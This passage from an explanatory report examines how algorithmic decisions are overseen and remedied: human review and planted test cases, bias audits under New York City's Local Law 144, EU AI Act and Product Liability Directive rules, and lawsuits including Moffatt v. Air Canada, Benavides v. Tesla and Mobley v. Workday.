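The model was only one cause of the scandal. The authority interpreted the repayment rules extremely harshly, and many parents came under suspicion through investigations of entire childcare agencies rather than through a risk score. Better information would have helped caseworkers question why a family was under review, but it would not have changed the size of the repayment.

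### Testing the reviewers

Green would require a government agency to justify its use of an algorithm before relying on anyone to oversee it, but he does not propose letting algorithms run without humans. The agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision at all and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then approve or reject this justification. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this shift from human to institutional oversight promising.

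The Joint Research Centre's results support his order of steps, because professionals made fairer choices with a fairer system but did not correct an unfair one. His proposal is harder to apply to a bank, which does not need voters' approval for its lending software. A financial supervisor could require the same justification, but it would have less democratic authority and might care more about the bank's losses than about refused applicants. The requirement would also delay useful systems, though a few months of testing seems reasonable for a model that affects thousands of people.

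Planted test cases can provide the evidence that Green asks for. Airport security services already do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to test whether screeners notice them. The bank could add two invented applications with known errors to an officer's queue each day for 100 days. If the officer caught 60 of the 200, the estimated catch rate would be 30%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. Planted cases also make errors in the queue more frequent, which may keep the officer more alert.

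The method measures only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, but it can still show when review is impossible. If the bank planted bills that the credit bureau wrongly listed as unpaid, and officers had no way to check them, the catch rate would be close to zero however hard they worked. Managers would then know to change the procedure instead of retraining the officers. They would also need to keep the invented applications out of real credit files and tell staff that such tests take place.

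Override rates are easier to measure but harder to interpret, because they don't show whether the overrides were right. Suppose two officers each handle 900 applications, the system's recommendation is wrong in 45 of each officer's cases, and each officer overrules 18 recommendations. Both have an override rate of 2%. If all of the first officer's changes are right, 27 errors remain, and if all of the second officer's changes are wrong, there are 63 errors. A rate of zero over thousands of cases is a reason to investigate, but a target for overruling would only encourage officers to change decisions at random.

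The bank can learn more by following up the applicants whom an officer approved against the model's advice, because it eventually finds out whether they repay. It cannot check confirmed refusals this way, but a second reviewer could reassess a random sample of them without seeing the score or the first officer's decision. This would take staff time, but it is one of the few ways to detect wrongful refusals among people who do not complain.

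### Hearing from the affected person

An officer who reviews a file before the decision usually has only the information in it. The affected person may know more, but often learns of the decision only after it has taken effect.

A case against Uber shows why human review after an automated decision is not always enough. The Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824.99 million in August 2026 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were inactive. Uber has stopped the violations and is appealing the fine. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair,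 said that a human should have reviewed these decisions first (Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026)).

Later review can nevertheless correct many errors when people provide new evidence. In 2023, private insurers in the American Medicare programme refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. The health research organisation KFF found that patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of these refusals, and that the insurers partly or fully reversed 81.7% of those. The figures include decisions made without AI, and people with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal. But most refusals remained in place because no one appealed against them.

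Zweifel-Keegan explains that businesses in California must generally either let people opt out of an automated decision or let them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn it, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions tools. A bank that chose to offer appeals would have to review only the cases in which someone objected.

An appeal might work better for this applicant than the officer's original review, because she could send her receipt for the telephone bill if the refusal letter had mentioned the bill.

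## Audits and what they can establish

An appeal can correct one refusal, but the person handling it would probably not notice if the bank's model refused some groups of applicants far more often than others. Finding such a pattern takes an audit, an examination against stated criteria. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that American and European rules require audits of AI but often don't make clear what an audit is.

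A statement that a model "passed its audit" means little unless the reader also knows which criteria the auditor applied, what evidence and access the auditor had, who paid for the audit, and what would have followed a bad result.

The choice of criterion alone can reverse an audit's verdict. In 2016 ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The vendor replied that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Researchers later showed that an imperfect tool generally cannot satisfy both criteria when the groups reoffend at different rates. An auditor free to choose the criterion after seeing the data could therefore have either passed or failed COMPAS.

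### Who audits, and what they examine

The bank's own audit department could carry out an internal audit. It can open the archive and question the loan officers, but it works for the organisation it examines. Verma, Padh and Thelisson also note in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) that outsiders rarely learn the results. In a contracted audit, the bank hires a firm and agrees on the scope with it. An independent auditor has no stake in the outcome but often has the least access. ProPublica, for example, worked from public records and never saw how COMPAS calculated its scores. The categories overlap when the law requires an independent audit but the audited company chooses and pays the auditor.

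Audits also differ in what they examine. An audit of the bank's processes would check whether someone approved the March change of cut-off and whether the officers had training. It could find no fault even if the model treated some applicants unfairly. An audit of outputs compares results across many applicants, so it can detect that unfairness, but it does not explain any particular refusal. To audit the refusal of the roof loan, an examiner would have to read its log, rerun the model and compare the credit bureau's entry with the applicant's receipt.

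Software can help check individual decisions. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies counterfactual tests to individual hiring decisions and refers a decision for human review when the measured bias exceeds a threshold. The threshold must be strict enough to catch harm without sending reviewers too many sound decisions. A threshold tuned on one set of data worked poorly on another, so each employer would need to calibrate its own. Such a test also looks only for bias, so it could miss errors that harm applicants regardless of sex or race, such as a telephone bill wrongly listed as unpaid.

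### The impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers that use such software to screen candidates in the city must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software.

The central measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

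Suppose the software screens 100 men and 100 women, and selects 40 of the men and 25 of the women. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.25, so the impact ratio for women is 0.25 ÷ 0.40 = 0.625. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The software would have had to select 32 women to reach 0.8. Local Law 144 does not adopt this threshold or any other minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.625, keep using the software and still comply with the city's law, although it may face a claim under other discrimination laws.

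A ratio of 0.625 does not show which rejections were wrong. If the software had selected women at the same rate as men, it would have selected 15 more women, but the calculation does not identify them.

A passing ratio shows even less about an individual. Suppose the software selects 40 men and 40 women, for a perfect ratio of 1. It could have chosen them by lottery, with no reason for any of the 120 rejections. Or it could have rejected a well-qualified woman because it misread the dates on her CV. Correcting that mistake would raise the number of women selected to 41 and the men's selection rate would then be 0.98 of the women's, so the software would pass the audit with or without the correction.

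When software scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do so, the ratio is 1. But an employer may interview only the ten highest scorers. If nine of them are men and one is a woman, the ratio for interviews is 0.01 ÷ 0.09, or about 0.11. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) criticises the required measures for failing to represent how employers use these tools.

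An audit's result can depend heavily on applicants whose sex or race the employer does not know. Suppose the software selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 36 ÷ 150 = 0.24 and the ratio would be 0.6. If all 50 were women and it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.43.

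These extremes are unlikely, as Gerchick and colleagues concede, but missing data is common. Of the 116 audits they collected, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios they could test might have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

### How Local Law 144 worked

In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers who organised the search found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024). Only 11 employers had published both.

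Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so these numbers do not show how many broke it. The law covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, software does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. All three depend on the employer's internal procedure. An employer that gives a software score 40% of the weight, and experience and references 30% each, is covered, but would not be if it changed the weights to 33% for the score, 34% for experience and 33% for references. Another employer could use the same software and reach the opposite conclusion about whether the law applies, and a candidate would have no formal way to challenge either employer's decision.

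Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer should have published one. Of the 26 firms that replied to their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One firm said it had stopped using its hiring software for jobs in New York.

Civil society and industry groups disagreed over the narrow definition while the rules were in draft. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and read the public comments on the draft. Civil society groups wanted to remove the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the test, and it remained in the rules.

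Even an employer covered by the law may prefer not to publish its audit. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected candidate sue, while the city's fines for not publishing run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. In the reports that Wright and colleagues found, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, though auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Selective publication would explain the difference, but so might auditors remembering their worst cases more readily.

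Later reports look less favorable. Of the 116 audits published by November 2024, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier count than it seems to, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and is included in the 53% if even one is below 0.8.

Some audits hardly tested the software. The law lets an auditor use test data if an employer has too few real cases, and 16% of the audit reports did so. Gerchick and colleagues found that in at least one of these, the auditor had generated the scores with a random number function. Random scores tend to favour no group, whatever the real software does.

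The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined the city's enforcement of the law from its first day until June 2025, and in a December 2025 report called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline never reached the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

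The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The comparison does not cover employers that had published no audit.

The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It had relied on complaints, which were unlikely to reveal much because candidates often did not know they had encountered the software. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

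Enforcement of Local Law 144 may become stricter. In November 2026 the law firm WilmerHale reported in its alert *Don't Try This in New York City* that the department had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The firm told companies to list the hiring tools they use. Law firms have a commercial reason to predict stricter enforcement, and the alert gives no example of a penalty under the law.

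### Audits and assessments elsewhere

Other laws choose different examiners and look at different things.

| Regime | Who examines | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144, New York City | An auditor whom the employer hires | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race |
| AI Act conformity assessment, from 2 December 2027 for listed uses | For most listed uses, the provider itself | The system's documentation, and the provider's quality management and development process |
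| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | An independent auditor, every year | Large developers of the most advanced general-purpose models |
| Colorado's 2024 act, repealed before it took effect | The deployer, or someone it hired | The risk that a system would discriminate |

None of these regimes requires anyone to examine why one applicant got a refusal.

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. Under Article 43, providers of systems for employment, education and public services do this assessment themselves, and so would the loan model's vendor. Verma and colleagues overstate the role of notified bodies, the outside assessors that EU member states appoint, by describing these bodies as evaluating such systems. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need a notified body, for example when the provider has not fully applied European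 standards, most of which do not exist yet. Authorities can still inspect a self-assessed system later and order corrections. But neither the vendor's self-assessment nor an inspection of its model would cover the bank's decision to raise its cut-off.

EU law does require outside auditors in another field. Since 2024 the Digital Services Act has required annual independent audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users, as *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes.

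The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois was the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The requirement does not apply to a company that makes only a credit-scoring model with forty inputs. If a bank asked a chatbot to assess loans, the audit might cover the chatbot's developer but not what the bank did with the answers.

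Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, developers could choose to have private bodies certify their safeguards. A certified developer could have used the certification in its defence if sued over an injury or property damage. The certification would not have examined decisions about individuals either. Reports that California has enacted the bill remain unconfirmed.

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required impact assessments, annual reviews and risk management programmes from 30 June 2026. In May 2026, SB 26-189 repealed these requirements and the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, and instead gave individuals rights to notice, correction and human review (Dupree and Bates, 2026, *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*).

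The change would help the loan applicant, who needs someone to correct one false entry. It would do less for a woman who was refused because the model scores women too low. Her notice might list her income and debts accurately, but she could not tell from it how the model had treated other women. The 2024 act would at least have required the bank to check for this bias, although the bank could have used its own staff to do so.

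### Should the law require independent audits?

The case for compulsory audits starts from the fact that applicants cannot see patterns in a bank's decisions, while the bank has a reason not to look for them because any it finds could be used as evidence against it. Auditors in New York met clients who had never thought to look for such patterns. One told Groves and colleagues about companies that collected no data on ethnicity or gender and concluded that their software could not be biased. Another said that clients went through something like the stages of grief when they saw their results. A few clients used the audit to introduce better records and clearer responsibilities, though these accounts come from people who sell audits.

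A common objection is that auditors have no agreed standards. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) says that compliance audits of algorithms lack defined norms and standardised practices. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) finds that Local Law 144 largely leaves auditors to decide how to gain access to a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it would be easy to pick rows of a client's data that gave excellent results. Another described a client that had no data on gender and assumed that half of its applicants were women.

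Legislators could fix much of this without waiting for a complete standard. They could specify the period the data must cover, ban invented scores and require every report to state how many applicants it leaves out. Gerchick and colleagues found employers replacing one year's audit with the next at the same web address, and recommend a public archive, a common format and a ban on overwriting old reports. Such rules would make audits comparable, but would not settle which measure of fairness is right. Legislators would have to choose one openly, because leaving the choice to each auditor invites them to pick a measure for the result it gives, and an auditor could have passed or failed COMPAS that way.

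An auditor that depends on the company it audits for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient. In New York, many auditors already had business relationships with the companies they audited, and some also sold those companies advice on how to pass. A few employers counted one of their own departments as an independent auditor. US law bars firms that audit public companies' accounts from selling those clients certain other services.

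Someone other than the audited company could choose the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports a test of this in Gujarat, India, where factories had hired their own pollution auditors. Officials instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it cannot isolate the effect of the payment. Repeating measurements is also harder with software, because a vendor may have replaced the model by the time a second auditor arrives, so the vendor would have to keep the old version and the data.

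A central fund would not give auditors access to vendors' data. New York City's Local Law 144 binds employers, but a software company outside the city's jurisdiction often holds the data an auditor needs. Auditors described non-disclosure agreements and long negotiations, and one called getting the vendor to cooperate one of the biggest obstacles to compliance. A state or the EU could also require vendors to cooperate.

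Audit costs are hardest for small organisations to bear. If an audit cost €50,000, a bank with 15,000 applications a year would pay about €3.30 for each, while a credit union with 300 would pay €167. Users of the same model could share one audit, and New York already lets auditors pool data from several employers. But pooling can hide what an individual employer does. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained. A shared audit of the loan model would miss the bank's cut-off of 600, so each lender would still need to check its own refusals. A simple comparison of refusal rates costs little once the bank has the data, although data protection law may limit what it can record about ethnicity.

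An auditor who visits the bank anyway could also draw 200 refusals at random each year and ask those applicants to check the facts the bank had used. In the example of the short formula, one applicant in ten has an unpaid bill on file, and if half of those entries are out of date, about 10 of the 200 should find a false one. The actual number would probably be higher, because the entry lowers the score and is therefore likely to be more common among refused applicants. The bank could reconsider those cases, and its supervisor could estimate how many others had the same problem without knowing it.

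## Liability and the proof it depends on

If such a check exposed the false telephone bill, the bank could reconsider the applicant's case, but she might already have borrowed the €12,000 elsewhere. Suppose the other lender charged her 9% a year and the bank would have charged 6%. Over five years of equal monthly payments, she would pay about €1,026 more in interest. To get that money back, she would have to find someone who is liable for it, and what she must prove depends on the form of liability.

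### Fault, other people's acts and defective products

Under fault liability, a claimant has to prove that the defendant did not take the care the law requires, that she suffered a loss the law compensates, and that the lack of care caused the loss. The applicant might argue that a careful bank would have asked her about an old €340 bill before refusing the loan. Many legal systems restrict claims for purely financial losses, which makes her claim harder.

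An employer is usually also liable for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, even if its managers did nothing careless. The applicant could therefore sue the bank over the loan officer's carelessness without suing the officer. She would still have to prove that someone working for the bank did something wrong. A model is not an employee, so the bank is liable in this way for a model's output only if its staff did something wrong in choosing, configuring or relying on the model.

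Under strict product liability, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it did everything a careful company would have done. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

### How gaps in the record defeat a fault claim

Suppose the bank kept only a copy of the refusal letter, and the credit bureau has since corrected its file. The applicant can use her receipt to prove that she paid the bill, but she cannot prove that the bank's data still listed it as unpaid, that the entry lowered her score, or that she would otherwise have passed. Even if the bank admits all this, it can reply that it was entitled to trust the bureau. The bureau can reply that the telephone company never reported the payment.

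A judge might be certain that one of these companies was careless but unable to tell which. Without records, the judge might put the chance at 45% for the bank, 35% for the bureau and 20% for the telephone company. In a court that requires a claim to be more likely true than not, the applicant would lose against all three. One saved message showing that the bureau had sent the bank a correction a week before the refusal could be enough for her to win. Some countries relax the rules when one of several defendants must have caused a loss, but these exceptions are usually narrow.

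The GDPR would help her with part of this. Article 82 entitles people to compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation, and the organisation in breach avoids liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible. If she could show that the bureau had broken its duty to keep accurate data, she would not have to prove carelessness. She would still need evidence that the entry changed the result, which she might get by using her right to an explanation.

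A fault claim can succeed on very little evidence when the chain is short. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to the law firm Lerners, the answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel, but Moffatt had not opened it. Air Canada refused him a refund.

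In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) decided the dispute for a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline in effect suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, according to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada’s remarkable denial of liability*. Rivers rejected this. He held that the airline owed a duty of care to people who used the chatbot and had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, as reported in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024).

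Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Nobody needed to find out why the chatbot had produced it, because the airline had published a false statement and he had relied on it. The loan applicant's loss came from an entry she never saw, so she could not have saved similar proof. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 strict liability rules for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. However, according to the directive's recitals, the numbered explanations that precede its articles, an older product counts as new from the moment a software update or continued learning substantially modifies it (European Union,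 *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024).

Suppose the X-ray software described earlier, which ranked patients by their hospital's scanner instead of their lungs, leads a radiologist to read a pneumonia patient's scan eleven hours late. The patient suffers permanent lung damage and sues the company that made the software.

She first has to show that the software is a product. Article 4 includes software in the definition, and the recitals add that this applies whether the hospital runs it on its own computers or over the internet. A provider under the AI Act counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that develops a product for its own use. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. It also excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book.

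Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large can expect, so a warning in the manual does not make a dangerous product safe. They must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. This closes Matthias's responsibility gap for compensation but does not settle whether anyone is to blame.

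The patient needs the maker's records to prove the defect. Article 9 lets her ask the court for them once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, perhaps the times on her scan and a second radiologist's opinion. The maker must then disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. Judges can protect trade secrets and order the maker to present technical evidence in an understandable form. The maker may also have to compile existing evidence into a new document, such as a table of average priorities for each hospital.

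The duty applies only to the parties to the case. If she sues only the maker and the hospital holds the log, she must rely on national rules on obtaining evidence from third parties, which the directive does not harmonise.

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant, but in the situations below it requires courts to presume some of what she has to prove.

| Situation | What the court presumes | Example |
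|---|---|---|
| The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | The defect | It withholds its test results for each hospital |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The defect | It lacks a safety check that the law requires |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The defect | It puts every scan from one hospital last, whatever the scan shows |
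| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link | A patient with a wrongly low priority gets treatment too late |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | She cannot show how the model ranked her scan, but other patients at her hospital also got low priorities |

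The last presumption matters most for machine learning. The patient does not have to explain how the system works, or why its workings make her case hard to prove. But the maker can rebut any of these presumptions, and will usually do so with its own records.

### Missing logs as evidence of a defect

Under one recital, the presumption for breaking a mandatory safety rule applies when a product is "not equipped with the means to log information" about its operation as EU or national law requires. A manufacturer that leaves out a required log to avoid creating evidence could therefore make the claimant's case easier.

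The recital covers a product that cannot keep a log, but not a hospital that deleted one. It also only guides the interpretation of Article 10, which requires that the broken rule be meant to protect against the risk of the damage that occurred. The maker could argue that logging rules exist to help authorities monitor systems, not to protect patients, though the recital gives the claimant a good answer.

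Some law must also require the log. The AI Act's logging duty will not apply to AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028. If the patient's software went on sale in 2027 without a log, she could not rely on the Act for this presumption.

The time limits for suing and for keeping logs do not match either. She has three years to sue under Article 16, counted from when she knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. The AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is only six months, so a log may be deleted long before she discovers that software was involved.

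### The manufacturer's defences

Under Article 11, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market, that the defect came from complying with a legal requirement, or that the defect probably arose after the sale. The last defence is much weaker for software, because it fails if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control.

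A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so the company's own ignorance does not count. This argument would probably fail for the maker of the X-ray software, because John Zech and colleagues had already reported in 2018 that models could recognise which hospital system a chest X-ray came from. Member states may exclude this defence for certain products.

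The maker cannot reduce what it owes the patient by pointing out that the head of radiology never compared the results for each hospital. Under Article 13, only the fault of the injured person, or of someone she is responsible for, can reduce the maker's liability. A contract cannot limit it either.

### Crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida lawsuit shows how much can depend on such records. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software. Claims Journal (2026) reports that he bent down to look for his dropped phone while the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

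Within moments of the crash, the car had automatically sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", a file showing what its cameras had detected, and then marked its own copy for deletion. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* describes how the plaintiffs tried for years to get this file, while Tesla told them it did not have it. In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained the car's computer from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker, who found the data within minutes. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its servers all along.

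The software had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 miles per hour a car covers 91 feet a second, so these detections came roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before the crash. The plaintiffs argued that the software had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Tesla argued that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching. The data fits both arguments, since signs and reflectors marked the end of the road and an attentive driver would probably have seen them before the software detected anyone.

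In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but made the company pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data. She upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

In July, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a coalition of business groups each filed a brief supporting Tesla. The coalition objected to the size of the award and to what it saw as a new duty to fit non-standard safety features. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

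Tesla's explanation that it could not find the file would probably have helped it less under the EU directive. Article 10 requires courts to presume a defect when a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, even without proof that the failure was intentional.

Records can also clear a manufacturer. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

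### Why the refused borrower gets nothing

Under the directive, people can claim compensation only for death or injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health, for damage to property, and for the destruction or corruption of data. Property used only for professional purposes is excluded, as is any data used for such purposes. According to the recitals, pure economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not create liability by themselves.

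The applicant's €1,026 is pure economic loss, which the directive does not cover, so she would receive nothing under it even if she proved that the vendor's model was defective. The same would be true of a woman refused because the model scores women too low. The false entry would not qualify as corrupted data under the directive either, because the bureau uses its files professionally. If the refusal had made the applicant clinically depressed, she would have a recognised injury, but a court might doubt that people expect safety from a credit score.

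She could still claim under national fault law, the GDPR or, where it applied, discrimination law. The European Commission proposed to make fault claims easier in 2022 with an AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. It would also have helped claimants with the link between a company's fault and a system's output. A claimant had to prove three things:

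1. The defendant had broken a duty of care meant to prevent the damage.
2. The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output.
3. The output had caused the damage.

The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the output, unless the defendant proved otherwise. The proposal covered any damage that national law compensates, which could include financial loss and discrimination.

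The proposal might still have failed this applicant. One recital excluded cases in which software only advised a human who then made the decision, because the damage could be traced to that human. The loan officer knew almost nothing about the score but confirmed the refusal with a click, so the bank could have argued that the proposal did not apply. The applicant would then have had to prove fault without relying on it.

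### The dispute reopened in October 2026

The Commission withdrew the proposed directive in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament returned to the subject in a debate on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that people hold its manufacturer liable. She wants a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI.

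Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules, some of which do not yet apply, and that Europe needs less regulation. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, had argued a week earlier that the Act was enough to deal with the risks of AI agents. But the centre-right is divided. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a German member of Kokalari's group, was among those pointing to gaps in the law.

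Van Sparrentak's comparison is less apt than it sounds, because the new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by software, just as it does for injuries caused by a charger. Her point about testing is better, because a company that has neither sold a model nor put it into service can use that as a defence under Article 11. People harmed by an experiment would then depend on national law.

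Kokalari's reply does not address compensation. The AI Act imposes duties on companies and lets authorities fine them, but it gives an injured or refused person no right to damages. National courts can still award damages under ordinary fault rules, which is a reasonable argument against a new directive where claimants can get the evidence. Where they cannot, reviving the 2022 text would help only if the legislature also dealt with decisions that a human formally confirms.

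### Mobley v. Workday

The issue in an American case is whether a vendor is liable for discrimination when its customers make the final decisions. Derek Mobley says that Workday's hiring software screened him out of more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disabilities. He sued Workday instead of the employers. American employment discrimination laws apply to employers and to agents who act on their behalf.

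Workday argued that it only supplied software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed because it was plausible that customers had delegated to Workday their traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates, as Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains. Workday also argued that counting vendors as agents would make the law's narrower category for employment agencies pointless. The judge replied that employment agencies are liable for failing to refer people on prohibited grounds, while an employer's agent can be liable for functions such as hiring (opinion quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*).

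Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported that in May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective claim. Much of the case concerns disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a group even if nobody intended it to. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law does not allow job applicants to bring disparate impact claims.

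*The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) reports that on 22 June the judge rejected most of Workday's objections to the latest version of the claims. She allowed a theory that the software used gaps in employment as a proxy for disability.

An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact rules low priority (Chang, 2026), so private lawsuits have become more important.

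On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse wider classes that could include millions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Members of the collective must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. The company says there is "no evidence" of this for the overwhelming majority of them. Each customer switches on and configures the features, and a rejected applicant cannot know which employers did so.

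Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it. Many of these claims could therefore fail for lack of accessible records before anyone decides whether the software discriminates.

The company also argues, less convincingly, that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. People who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected or heard nothing, so their reports cannot show whether the features made rejection more likely. That would require comparing the outcomes of everyone who applied to each group of employers, including those who got jobs.

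These are one side's arguments, and the court has not ruled on whether Workday discriminated. It is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

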